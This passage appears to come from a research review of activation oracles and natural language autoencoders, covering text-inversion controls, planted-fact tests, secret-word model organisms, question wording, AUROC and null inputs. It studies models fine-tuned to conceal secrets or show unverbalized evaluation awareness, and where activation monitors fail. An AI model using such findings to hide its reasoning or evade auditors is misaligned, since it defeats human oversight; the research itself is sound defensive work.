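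Later work recovers more from a single activation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built an activation reader that deliberately uses text inversion. One model reconstructs a passage of up to 64 tokens from the activation of its last token. A second model, which receives neither the passage nor the activation, answers questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 0.61 out of 1 on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.42 for an activation oracle and 0.48 for an activation reader trained on LatentQA. Some of the lead comes from extra training that matched the test. The training rewarded reconstructions from which Qwen3-32B could answer questions, and the same model answered and graded the test questions. Before the extra training, the method scored 0.46, about level with the other two. All the questions were about the content of the passage,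 so an oracle's score on questions like these is no evidence that it can do more than recover text.

The control also depends on how much text the ordinary model receives. If it sees only the tokens whose activations the oracle received, it is at a disadvantage, because those activations also encode earlier text. A fairer comparison gives it the whole transcript up to that point. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues also trained a text-only copy of the model on the same questions as the oracle. This copy performed about as well as the oracle, but they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence.

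Even a reliable tie would not prove that the oracle works by text inversion. The text-only copy starts from the same weights as the target model, so it can compute much the same activations as it processes the transcript. A tie would mean that the oracle adds nothing for someone who wants to monitor a model and can read the transcript. The oracle could still help establish which activations contain a piece of information, or help with a fine-tuned target model, whose activations the copy does not reproduce.

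A tie can also occur because both models already know the relevant facts from training, as Jakkli and colleagues encountered with politically sensitive topics. They asked an oracle for a Qwen model what the model was hiding in its responses to three prompts, on Tiananmen Square, the Falun Gong and the detention of Uyghurs. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript did about as well, and on two of the prompts gave more detail about what the response left out. The transcript does not contain the missing facts, but the oracle and the ordinary copy both started as Qwen, which had learned about these events in its original training.

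### Facts that never occur in the text

If the prompt neither states nor hints at a planted fact, text inversion can't explain a correct answer about it. To rule out the activation reader's own knowledge as well, the fact must be one the reader could not have learned elsewhere. Li and colleagues made three versions of PersonaQA, a set of facts about invented people, to separate these explanations. In the first, the facts fit the person's name, so someone with an Italian name is likely to come from Italy. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, both the people and their attributes are fantasy inventions, so no model could have seen them before. The researchers fine-tuned the target model on each version, and later ran two further tests in which the activation reader had also learned fantasy facts.

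| Facts | Has the target model learned them? | Has the activation reader learned them? | Accuracy over six attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Yes | No | 1–72% |
| Shuffled | Yes | No | 0–8% |
| Fantasy | Yes | No | 0% |
| Fantasy, larger set of people | Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| Fantasy | No | Yes | 12–45% |

These scores are for the activation reader trained on LatentQA. The 72% in the first row is for country of origin, the attribute easiest to guess from a name. After shuffling, accuracy on that attribute fell to 3%, although the target model had learned the shuffled facts too. Li and colleagues also found that the reader's answers about the shuffled model matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. The reader was mostly recovering the name and guessing the facts from it.

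In the last row, the target model had never learned the fantasy facts, so an activation reader that reported only the target model's knowledge should have scored zero. It averaged 27%, against 24% in the row above, where the target model had learned the facts. Some of this is guessing, because Li and colleagues limited each attribute in the larger set to at most ten possible values, and an activation reader that had learned the list could often score about 10% by guessing. The comparison is rough because the two tests may involve different people, but the scores provide no evidence that the target model's knowledge contributed anything.

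The zeros for the fantasy facts are harder to interpret, because the activations for a name may not contain the person's attributes. In the larger set, a linear probe identified only 18 to 38% of the attributes, and some of those would also be guesses. The correct answers are stronger evidence against this activation reader than the misses, because those in the last row could not have come from the target model.

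Li and colleagues used eight-billion-parameter models and an activation reader trained only on LatentQA, so their results don't show how well a more broadly trained oracle would do. The oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained also scored low on shuffled facts, but did better than the same models without oracle training. When given two options for each attribute, the fully trained oracles clearly outperformed both Patchscopes and oracles trained only on LatentQA, on all four models. These oracles seem to extract a little information that the text lacks.

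### Identical tokens and different internal states

Fine-tuning a model for every fact takes effort, and many audit questions are about what a model is currently doing, such as whether it has detected a problem. For these questions, an experimenter can look for two situations where the same words appear but the model's internal state should differ.

Jakkli and colleagues did this with 25 pairs of problems. In each pair, one problem was complete and the other lacked information needed to solve it. For instance, one gave the length and width of a rectangular swimming pool, and the other gave only its floor area. They had Qwen3-32B work on both, and searched its reasoning for phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in both versions and contained no information about whether the problem was complete. They found 54 such phrases, and gave the oracle the activations from each phrase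 in both versions.

The oracle gave the same classification for both versions of the prompt in 53 of the 54 pairs, so its answer was useless for telling complete prompts from incomplete ones. For 59% of the phrases (about 32 of 54), it classified the complete prompt as missing something. Because only one answer differed between versions, it must have done the same for 57 to 61% of the incomplete prompts. It also never named the missing item in 54 attempts. If the 54 phrases were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%. But they come from only 25 pairs of problems, and treating those pairs as the independent units raises the limit to about 11%.

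The activations may not have contained the information. Bauer and colleagues, who adapted the test for their benchmark, describe its questions as ones where the model lacks a key piece of information without recognising the gap. If the target model did not detect that the pool's dimensions were missing, its activations would not represent the problem, and even a perfect oracle could not find it there. A probe trained to separate complete from incomplete prompts at these same tokens would help settle this. A yes/no classification can also hide a small shift in the oracle's probabilities, so 53 identical answers do not prove that the activations had no effect.

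If an oracle passed this kind of test, text inversion could still explain the result. The words at the probed tokens are identical, but the activations also encode earlier text, so an oracle could recover the phrase about the floor area and then infer for itself that the dimensions were missing. A failure is easier to interpret because it means that the oracle did not even recover the difference in the earlier text.

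The benchmark from Bauer and colleagues includes a more general version. It takes activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully. Their improved training recipe substantially raised the score on this test. But the test measures sensitivity to context, and an oracle's answers can differ even when both are wrong.

### Backtracking and upstream edits

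Models often interrupt their reasoning with a word such as "Wait" and try something else. The reason isn't always clear from the preceding text, so this backtracking is a realistic case for an oracle.

Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 pieces of reasoning on arithmetic problems with Qwen3-32B and had a language model find the points where the reasoning changed course. They kept only the points where the preceding text did not make the reason for the change obvious. At each point, they asked the oracle three questions and tried giving it activations from three selections of tokens: the five before the change, the word "Wait" with the full stop before it, and both together. In one case, the oracle had to explain why the model was about to backtrack using activations from only the number "-4006" and the full stop after it.

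About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone left about 5%, or roughly 100 of 2,300 points. In another comparison, on 181 cases, a language model given only the probed tokens answered none correctly, but it answered 51 correctly when also given the user's prompt.

The remaining 5% could understate or overstate how often the oracle detects something beyond the text. The filter removes every case that the text could explain, including any in which the oracle relied on the model's internal state. Some of the remaining answers may also be lucky guesses. An experimenter could estimate how many by giving the oracle activations from a different problem and counting how often its answers were still right.

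The low score also reflects how few activations the oracle received. With a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, Bauer and colleagues scored explanations of backtracking on a scale up to 5. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. When Qwen3-8B itself answered the same question after reading the full text, the oracle matched its score with about 20 activations and exceeded it with 50. An experimenter who uses only one or two tokens may therefore underestimate what an oracle can do. But using more tokens also gives the oracle more text to recover.

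To test this directly, Jakkli and colleagues took cases where the oracle had correctly explained why the model backtracked. They edited the model's earlier reasoning to contain a different mistake, so that the model would backtrack for a new reason, but left the tokens that supplied the activations unchanged. An oracle that responds to the model's internal state should then give the new reason.

In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b². The researchers changed the reasoning so that it checked the last digit instead. The probed tokens were ". Wait," in both versions. The oracle's explanation correctly changed from algebraic identities to checking digits. However, the words "units digit" came immediately before the probed tokens in the edited text, so the oracle could have changed its answer by recovering those two words.

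Every correct update in the experiment repeated a keyword from just before the probed text. This is the most direct evidence that text inversion explains many of the oracle's successes, but it comes from only 15 edited pieces of reasoning. Those 15 are not a random sample, because many other edits made the model stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason. A larger experiment could place the edit further back and keep the last sentence or two before the probe identical as well, which would make a correct update much harder to attribute to a nearby keyword.

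### Tests that text inversion cannot pass

Defenders of the method can reply that some tasks are designed so that text inversion cannot solve them, and that activation readers pass some of these tasks. The main example is the secret-word task, where all the target models receive the same prompts, so recovering the prompt cannot reveal which word belongs to which model.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues used this design in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They fine-tuned four models to produce twelve target models, each concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and left the verbalizers unchanged. They then generated a description for every token of the same prompts, which contained none of the three words. The descriptions named the target model's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions, and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%.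 Text inversion can't explain why the same prompt led to three different words, so the descriptions must depend on something that fine-tuning changed in the activations.

A secret word recovered from an activation may be a lasting trace of fine-tuning rather than part of the model's current reasoning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning, and finds the secret word most readily near the start of the prompt. For two of the models tested, the success rate peaked at the formatting tokens of the system message. The model has no user request to respond to at that point, so the word is more likely a lasting effect of fine-tuning than a thought about the conversation. Either would be useful to an auditor looking for a hidden objective, but success on this task is weak evidence that an activation reader can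 follow a model's reasoning from one step to the next.

Steering is another way to rule out text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of a pirate to a model's activations, at strengths from 0 to 1, and asked the oracle whether the model was behaving strangely and what it was thinking about. At a strength of 0.15, the model's text was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read it noticed no change, but the oracle detected the shift. At 0.5, the text was fully pirate-like, so the change was obvious from the text alone.

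The result at 0.15 shows that an oracle can detect something in the activations before it is visible in the text. But the result covers only one concept, talking like a pirate, which is an easy one because it is among the traits in the oracle's training data. The experimenters also inserted the concept into the activations, so the oracle did not have to detect anything the model had worked out. Jakkli and colleagues describe the settings in which oracles succeed as narrower and closer to the training data. Another such setting was a multiple-choice test on the reasons for backtracking, where the oracle scored 66% and a language model that saw only the probed tokens scored 47%. The test had 15 questions, so the oracle got ten right and the language model seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

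The oracles performed at or near chance on the three tasks the researchers designed to exclude text inversion, including the missing-information test, although Bauer and colleagues dispute the scoring of one task. The researchers regard the limitations as fixable and recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include tasks that control for text inversion.

The secret side constraint task, which gives its instructions in Base64, comes closest among the tasks oracles have passed to testing what a model works out as it responds. The oracle's 59% on this task can't come from a lasting trace of one secret, because the instruction changes from prompt to prompt. But the encoded instruction is part of the text, so an oracle that recovered the string accurately could decode it without the target model's help. Giving the same encoded prompt to a text-only copy of the model would show how much of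 the 59% this could explain.

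## How the wording of the question changes the answer

An activation oracle receives a set of activations and a question, and changing either can change its answer. To learn what the activations contain, an experimenter therefore has to find out how much the answer depends on the question, by keeping the activations the same and varying only the wording.

### The wording test

1. The experimenter chooses cases with known answers, records the activations, and fixes the layer, the token positions and the method of injection.
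2. The experimenter writes several wordings of the question before looking at any results.
3. The oracle answers every wording about the same activations.
4. The experimenter scores all the wordings by the same rule and reports each score, along with the spread:

spread = highest A(w) − lowest A(w)

Here A(w) is the score under wording w. The average can hide differences between wordings, because scores of 40% and 80% have the same average as two scores of 60%. If the oracle samples its answers at random, scores will also vary when the wording stays the same. Repeating one wording several times shows how much of the spread is due to sampling.

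Karvonen and colleagues' prompt format puts the activation placeholders before the question, so the oracle processes the injected vectors the same way whatever question follows. The wording can change the answer only by changing how the oracle uses that information.

Four kinds of change are worth testing separately.

| Change | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "official currency" becomes "monetary unit" | The oracle recalls a different fact or phrase |
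| Open or closed question | "What will the model say?" becomes "Will the model say walk or drive?" | The oracle has a list of answers to choose from |
| Order of options | "evaluation or deployment" becomes "deployment or evaluation" | The oracle favours whichever option comes first or last |
| Misleading addition | "I think it is the forint" | The oracle repeats the suggestion |

### Open and closed questions

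The clearest demonstration uses a puzzle in which a user wants to wash a car, says that the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested whether an activation oracle could detect this choice before the model wrote it.

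Jo first ran a positive control, a test on cases where the answer is certain to be available. For 16 responses that recommended walking, the oracle received activations from a short span of text starting where the model states its recommendation. That text already contained the answer, so text inversion would have been enough to pass. Jo set the pass mark in advance at roughly 10 correct answers out of 16.

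The oracle failed badly when the question was "What answer is this model going to give?" It was right 3 times with single activations, 3 times with a majority vote over five tokens, and twice when it received the whole span at once. In most of these failures, the oracle gave no answer rather than a wrong one. For 10 of the 16 responses in the majority-vote version, at least four of the five votes contained no answer.

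Jo then kept the activations, the positions and the whole-span injection, and changed only the question.

| Question | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

The gap between 2 and 11 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 16 responses are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, even if both successes under the first wording were failures under the last. The middle wording's score of 7 is too close to the other two scores to draw any conclusion about that wording.

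Unlike the open questions, the closed question also has a control for guessing. An oracle that picked "walk" or "drive" by tossing a coin would get 11 or more right about one time in ten. But this oracle usually answers "drive" when the activations come from unrelated text, so 11 answers of "walk" are unlikely to be guesses. The control works only for "walk", because an oracle that answers "drive" may just be giving its default answer.

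Jo conjectures that closed questions work better because they resemble the oracle's training data. This is plausible, since yes/no questions make up about a third of the standard training mix. Naming the options might also help by steering the oracle away from useless replies, as forced choice does, although the oracle still writes its answer freely. The three questions can't separate these explanations because they also differ in what they ask about: an answer, a recommendation, and what the model will say. Comparing "What is the model going to say?" with "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" would isolate the effect of naming the options.

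### A positive control for every wording

The study's result depended on which question Jo asked. If Jo had tried only the first question, Jo would naturally have concluded that the oracle can't detect the model's choice. With the closed question, the oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses, even when it received activations from just before the model stated its recommendation.

Jo concludes that a negative result from an oracle is uninformative without a positive control that uses exactly the same wording. Suppose an auditor asks an oracle what a model is trying to conceal, and the answer contains nothing suspicious. Before treating this as reassuring, the auditor should ask the oracle the same question, word for word, about a model with a planted secret. If the oracle doesn't reveal that secret, its answer about the first model is no evidence that the first model is concealing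 nothing. Success with a different wording, such as "What is the secret word?", doesn't help, because that wording may work where the auditor's does not.

The control also has to be about as hard as the real task. Jo's control only required the oracle to recover a word that the model had just written. Passing it shows that the oracle can use the question, but not that it could detect something the text never mentions. A planted fact that is absent from the text is a better control for an audit. The evidence for the rule comes from one oracle, one layer and one puzzle, and 11 out of 16 barely passes. But the rule doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since a single wording that fails when the answer is in the text is enough to show why the control is necessary.

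### Paraphrases that should make no difference

Jo's questions differ in more than phrasing. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* includes a more systematic test of small changes in wording. It uses the same six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country or the company behind a product. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four alternative wordings for each kind, and the experimenters compared the scores for these with the scores for the original, using activations from layer 15 only.

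The four paraphrases lowered the score of the activation reader trained on LatentQA by an average of 0.044, and that of the untrained Patchscopes method by 0.014. These drops are small, but they are averages over many tasks and wordings. With the original wordings, the trained reader scored about 0.61 at this layer and Patchscopes only about 0.10. Patchscopes therefore lost about 15% of its original score and the trained reader about 7%, so the smaller absolute drop doesn't show that Patchscopes is more robust.

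Some individual wordings lowered performance far more. On questions about the country a food comes from, performance fell by as much as 60% when the prompt changed from "The birthplace of origin for" to "The birthplace of". This is probably a relative drop, because even the trained reader scored only 0.30 on this task at layer 15. A 60% relative drop from that score would leave 0.12. An experimenter who happened to use the second wording would conclude that the reader could barely do the task.

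In one example where the wording of the question could change the answer, the activations came from a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the correct answer was the New Zealand dollar.

| Wording | Answer from the trained reader |
|---|---|
| The official currency of | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| The monetary unit of | New Zealand dollar |
| The legal tender of | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
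| The national currency of | New Zealand fifty-cent coin |
| What is the official currency? | New Zealand dollar |

The reader identified New Zealand every time, so it had recovered the subject of the text. The wording affected whether it recalled the currency's name or repeated the coin from the text. A wrong answer under one wording therefore doesn't show that the reader missed the relevant part of the activation.

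### Misleading additions

The experimenters also wrote two prompts that suggested a wrong answer. One was tentative, along the lines of "I think the official currency is the forint, but I'm not sure", and the other presented a wrong answer as certain. These prompts lowered scores more than the paraphrases did, especially for the trained reader.

In the New Zealand example, the reader answered that the currency was the dollar when the prompt tentatively suggested the forint, but that it was "indeed the Shekel" when the prompt stated that it must be the shekel. Li and colleagues found that the reader was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a common subject, such as the United States, than about a less common one, such as Ukraine. If that pattern holds generally, the reader rejects wrong suggestions partly because of its general knowledge and not because of the activation. It would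 then be least likely to reject them on the questions auditors care about most, such as whether a particular model has a hidden objective, because general knowledge doesn't help answer those.

Few auditors would state a wrong answer in their question, but many natural questions suggest an answer. "Why is the model trying to deceive the user?" presupposes deception, and an oracle may supply a reason even if there was no deception. A simple check is to also ask the question with the opposite assumption, such as "Why is the model being honest with the user?" If the oracle readily explains both, neither answer is evidence about the model.

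### Why accuracy can move while the ranking stays the same

For yes/no questions, a rewording can change the accuracy a great deal without changing how well the oracle tells cases apart. The oracle gives some probability to "Yes" and some to "No", and their ratio gives a score:

m = log( p(Yes) / p(No) )

The score m is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The oracle answers "Yes" when m is above zero. If one phrasing lowers m by the same amount for every case, cases just above zero change from "Yes" to "No", but the order of the cases stays the same.

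The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) measures only the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented example below has four sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily, and four ordinary ones. The second wording raises every score by 2, and the third raises every score by 4.5.

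| Wording | Scores of sycophantic responses | Scores of ordinary responses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −2.5 | −1.2, −3.0, −3.5, −4.0 | 50% | 0.875 |
| B | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.8, −1.0, −1.5, −2.0 | 75% | 0.875 |
| C | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.0 | 3.3, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 50% | 0.875 |

The oracle always answers "No" under wording A and "Yes" under wording C. Its accuracy is 50% with both wordings, although the sycophantic response has the higher score in 14 of the 16 possible pairs.

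Bauer and colleagues found this pattern in real oracles. Those built on Qwen models often answered "No" regardless of the question. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. In their experience, asking whether a response is "somewhat sycophantic" instead of "sycophantic" can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUROC stays relatively stable. They recommend AUROC as the default measure for yes/no questions.

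Rewording can still change AUROC. Adding "somewhat" also changes the meaning of the question, and may raise the scores of borderline cases more than those of clear ones, which would alter the ranking. AUROC can't be used for free-text answers, which have no single score to rank.

A good AUROC is also of limited help to an auditor with one response and one answer, who needs a threshold to turn the score into a decision. In the example, a threshold of −2 under wording A gives the same decisions as a threshold of zero under wording B. An auditor can find such a threshold by testing the oracle on planted cases, but has to use the same wording there as in the audit, because a threshold chosen for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

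### Conflicting results on sycophancy

The distinction between accuracy and AUROC is central to a disagreement about whether oracles can detect sycophancy at all. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports little success on such tasks. Bauer and colleagues describe its sycophancy result as near chance and attribute it largely to the oracle's tendency to answer "No" rather than to missing information.

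An oracle's bias toward a default answer can explain low accuracy but not a low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. An oracle with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on a sycophancy test would rank the cases poorly even after a correction for its default answer. Poor calibration can therefore explain an oracle's errors only where its scores separate the cases better than its answers do.

The two groups' experiments also differed in ways that could affect the ranking itself.

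- **Model.** Jakkli and colleagues tested the publicly released Qwen3 oracles, and used the 32-billion-parameter model for their work on backtracking and missing information. Bauer and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3-8B. An oracle for one model may rank cases better than an oracle for another.
- **Token window.** Bauer and colleagues give the oracle at least 20 tokens' worth of activations by default in their benchmark, though they don't state the window behind the 0.83. The backtracking tests by Jakkli and colleagues used only a few tokens. On that task a longer window helped considerably, and it may help with sycophancy too.
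- **Data.** The test with the AUROC of 0.83 draws on Scruples, a dataset of personal accounts of moral conflicts, and uses activations from the target model's written reasoning. Sycophancy may be easier to detect there than in other conversations, especially if the reasoning discusses how to please the user.

The last point matters because, if the written reasoning makes the sycophancy obvious, text inversion alone could produce an AUROC of 0.83.

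The disagreement therefore doesn't settle whether oracles can detect sycophancy in general. The result from Bauer and colleagues shows that near-chance accuracy is weak evidence that an oracle has no useful information, but it doesn't show that the information was there in the earlier experiment. The most direct test would be to compute both measures on both datasets, with the same oracle, wording and token window, and to add a text-only model for comparison.

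### The order of the options

When a question names two options, their order may also bias the oracle towards the first or the last. Jo's closed question always put "walk" before "drive", so the oracle's tendency to answer "drive" on unrelated text could be a bias towards the word or towards the final option. Telling these apart would require reversing the order.

To correct for this, the experimenters in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* take the logit for "evaluation" minus the logit for "deployment" under each order and average the two differences. If s is the oracle's actual leaning towards "evaluation" and b is its preference for the option named first, then

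evaluation first: d₁ = s + b

deployment first: d₂ = s − b

average: (d₁ + d₂)/2 = s

Suppose s is 0.5 and b is −2, a strong preference for the last option. The oracle scores −1.5 when "evaluation" comes first, so it answers "deployment". When the order is reversed, it scores 2.5 and answers "evaluation". The average of the two scores is 0.5, a weak leaning towards "evaluation" that neither answer shows on its own.

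The correction is exact only if the preference for a position is equally strong in both orders. It also doesn't remove any preference for the word "evaluation" itself, which has the same effect in both orders and so becomes part of s. If b is the same for every activation, AUROC doesn't need the correction, because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Averaging is most useful when the experimenter needs an answer rather than a ranking, or when the strength of the position bias varies between activations.

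The published results fit this account. The experimenters had trained their target model to write a special symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation, and they checked whether the oracle's scores predicted the symbol. They tried 18 versions of the test, combining two forms of the question, three layers and three ways of handling the order of the options (each order alone and the average). The best version used a single order, with "deployment" first, and had a median AUROC of 0.632 over four benchmarks. None of the averaged versions did better, but the experimenters picked the best of the 18 by its score on the test data, so this result doesn't count against averaging.

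In the same experiment, the combination of wording, option order and layer that worked best for the oracle gave a median AUROC of only 0.362 when the oracle's extra training was switched off. The best of the 18 combinations for this untrained model gave 0.580, which reduced the oracle's lead from 0.27 to about 0.05. Because 0.362 is below 0.5, the untrained model's scores mostly ranked the cases backwards, and reversing them would have given it a median of about 0.64, level with the oracle. A fair comparison therefore uses the wording, option order and direction of scoring that work best for each method on one set of cases, and tests both methods on another.

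## What activation readers say when there is nothing to read

An activation oracle produces an answer whatever vectors it receives, so part of any answer may come from the question or the oracle's training. To measure that part, an experimenter keeps the question the same, supplies a null input and records the default answer. If an oracle describes one model as hiding a password and gives the same answer about a model that is hiding nothing, neither answer is evidence of a hidden password.

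### Five null inputs

There are several ways to remove the information, and each leaves something different in place.

| Null input | What the oracle still receives | What a specific answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Injection switched off | The question and the bare placeholders | The question and the oracle's own knowledge are enough |
| Random direction | A meaningless vector at normal strength | Any disturbance at the placeholders can lead to this answer |
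| Mean activation | Whatever the target model's activations have in common | The answer needs nothing specific to one text |
| Activations from unrelated text | Real content on another subject | The oracle answers even when the content has no bearing on the question |
| Same prompt, model without the planted fact | Everything except the fact | The prompt leads to the answer without the fact |

For a planted fact, the last of these most closely matches the real test. Li and colleagues ran a version of it using a target model that had never learned their fantasy facts.

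Unrelated text is a null input only for some questions. A soup recipe is a null input for the question of whether a user should walk or drive to a car wash, but not for "Is the model being honest?", which has a true answer for almost any text. For a question like that, the experimenter needs to use cases where the right answer is known to be harmless and count how often the oracle reports a problem anyway.

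### Zero vectors and random noise

A vector of zeros looks like the obvious way to give an oracle nothing. The injection formula makes it a poor choice:

r' = r + s · |r| · h/|h|

If every entry of h is zero, h/|h| is 0/0, which is undefined, and the oracle's input depends on how the code handles it. Without a safeguard, the code produces "not a number", which spreads through every later calculation and ruins the output. Many programs prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The fraction is then zero and r' equals r, just as if the injection were switched off. A published result for "zero input" therefore means little unless the experimenters describe how their code handles this case. Setting s to zero avoids the problem, because the experimenter can then leave out the whole term.

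Natural language autoencoders have the same difficulty. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, they rescale every vector to the fixed length √d, where d is the number of entries, so a zero vector again gives 0/0. They also replace a token with the activation instead of adding the activation to it, so leaving the original token there gives the verbalizer an input it did not receive in training.

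Random noise causes the opposite problem, because the formula adds it at full strength however small it is. In a model such as Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand, so adding it makes the placeholder's vector about 1.4 times as long and turns it by about 45 degrees. Because this change is large, an oracle's response to noise doesn't show how it would respond to a faint signal.

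Noise can also enter a comparison between two models. If fine-tuning changed nothing at some token, the true difference between their activations is zero, but small numerical errors can take its place. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* shows how large they can be. On Qwen3.6-27B, one fast implementation of attention (the step that combines information from different tokens) gave activations whose cosine similarity to the reference version was only 0.87 to 0.97. Identical directions would score 1. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, the difference has a length of

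√(2 − 2c)

times theirs. That comes to about 0.24 for a similarity of 0.97 and 0.51 for 0.87. An auditor who processed the two models with different software could thus give the oracle a difference made up largely of numerical error, and the formula would inject it at full strength. Two other implementations stayed above 0.9999, which keeps the difference below about 1.5% of the original length, but the formula enlarges that as well. A sensible null test for such comparisons is to run the original model twice, with the same settings as in the audit, and ask the oracle about the difference.

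### Null inputs the oracle never met in training

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles only on activations from the original model, so that model's activations on unrelated text resemble the training data. The training data as described contains no bare placeholders, random directions or mean activations.

An oracle's behaviour on unfamiliar input may not predict its behaviour in an audit. In the steering experiment by Jakkli and colleagues, the pirate vector at full strength made the target model produce an endless row of fours, and the oracle then returned empty responses. These responses are weak evidence that the oracle will refuse to answer when it should, because the activations were far from anything in its training. The same oracle could still invent an answer when given ordinary activations unrelated to the question. Similarly, nonsense in response to random noise is weak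 evidence that an oracle invents things about real text.

Testers can make a random vector more realistic by drawing it with a spread similar to that of real activations and adding it to the mean activation. The result includes the component that all of the target model's activations share. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* argues that difference vectors probably lie outside an autoencoder's training data because they lack this component.

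Familiarity also complicates the comparison with a model that lacks the planted fact. If that model is the original one, the null input is more familiar to the oracle than the real input from the fine-tuned model. A change in the answer could come from the planted fact or from any other effect of fine-tuning. A better match is a model that went through the same fine-tuning with a different fact. For example, each of the 20 secret-word models can supply null inputs for the others.

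### Measuring the answers

Four figures describe what an activation reader does with null inputs.

- The share of specific claims is how often it asserts something definite about the target model.
- The distribution of default answers is how often it gives each particular answer.
- The abstention rate is how often it declines to answer or responds that the activation does not show the thing in question.
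- The false alarm rate is how often it reports the problem that the auditor is looking for.

Suppose an experimenter asks an oracle what a model is hiding, using activations from 100 ordinary conversations in which the model hides nothing. 50 of the oracle's answers are specific, 30 are vague, and 20 are "can't tell". The share of specific claims is 50% and the abstention rate is 20%. If 35 of the 50 specific answers are "a password", that is the default answer. The false alarm rate is 50% if an auditor would act on any specific answer. If the auditor would act only on a claim of deliberate deception, and four answers make that claim, the rate is 4%.

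None of these figures means much without the matching figure for informative inputs. An oracle that always abstained would have no false alarms and would be useless. For a particular answer a, the two can be combined into a ratio:

weight of a = (share of a when the fact is present) / (share of a on null inputs)

A weight of 1 means the answer is no evidence either way. A weight above 1 favours the fact, and a weight below 1 counts against it.

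The number of null inputs limits how small a false alarm rate the experimenter can claim. If none of 24 independent null inputs sets off an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%. It takes about 300 such inputs without a false alarm to lower that limit to 1%.

### Forced choice cannot abstain

Forced-choice scores add up to one even if the activation carries no information and the oracle assigns every candidate a very low probability. Forced choice always selects a candidate, so the abstention rate is zero by construction.

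The remedy is to run the same list on null inputs and compare. If P(w) is the forced-choice score of the word w for the activation under study, and P₀(w) is its average score on null inputs, then the ratio P(w)/P₀(w) measures how far the activation moved the oracle towards that word. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

| Word | Null inputs | Activation under study | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
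| moon | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| ship | 30% | 45% | 1.50 |
| snow | 10% | 5% | 0.50 |

Plain forced choice returns "moon", although the activation made that word less likely than usual. The ratio of each word's probability to its default probability favours "ship". This ratio can be unreliable for words with a tiny default probability, because a small random change can alter it greatly, so it needs its own test on planted words. For yes/no questions, the equivalent is to subtract the average null score from each score. This could correct the Qwen oracles' tendency to answer "No".

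The secret-word results show why the default matters more in forced choice than in free text. On Qwen3-8B, 98% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 candidate words, so fewer than 90 named one. Even if all of those had been "moon", the oracle would have answered "moon" for under 2% of the samples from the other 19 models. Its high accuracy on "moon" therefore can't come from a general tendency to give that answer.

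Forced choice does not provide the same reassurance. The same oracle made about 2,100 errors in 6,000 samples, each time naming a wrong word from the list. If these errors were spread evenly, the false alarm rate would be about 2% for each word, but if they all named the same word, that word's rate would be 37%. Overall accuracy would be 64.6% in both cases, so an experimenter should also report how often the oracle wrongly names each word.

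Oracles also give default answers in free text, but these are harder to recognise. Torrielli and colleagues separated wrong answers that repeated a word from the question put to the oracle, such as "secret", from those that repeated a word from the target model's prompt, such as "password". An oracle can produce the first kind without using the activations, while the second kind looks like text inversion. But an oracle asked for a secret word might write "password" even if it didn't get the word from the activations. Asking the same question about activations from prompts that never mention a password would show which explanation is right.

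### A default answer of "drive"

Jo ran a null test on the closed question about walking or driving to the car wash, using activations from eight unrelated prompts on subjects such as philosophy, arithmetic, recipes and code. In 24 answers, the oracle answered "drive" 19 times and "walk" 4 times, and mentioned both options once.

Jo had worried that the oracle would be biased towards answering "walk", which would have weakened the main finding that it detected an early choice to walk. Before running the control, Jo decided that 40 to 60% "walk" answers would support the finding and that 70% or more would indicate a bias. The actual share was 17%, below both ranges, which strengthens the finding.

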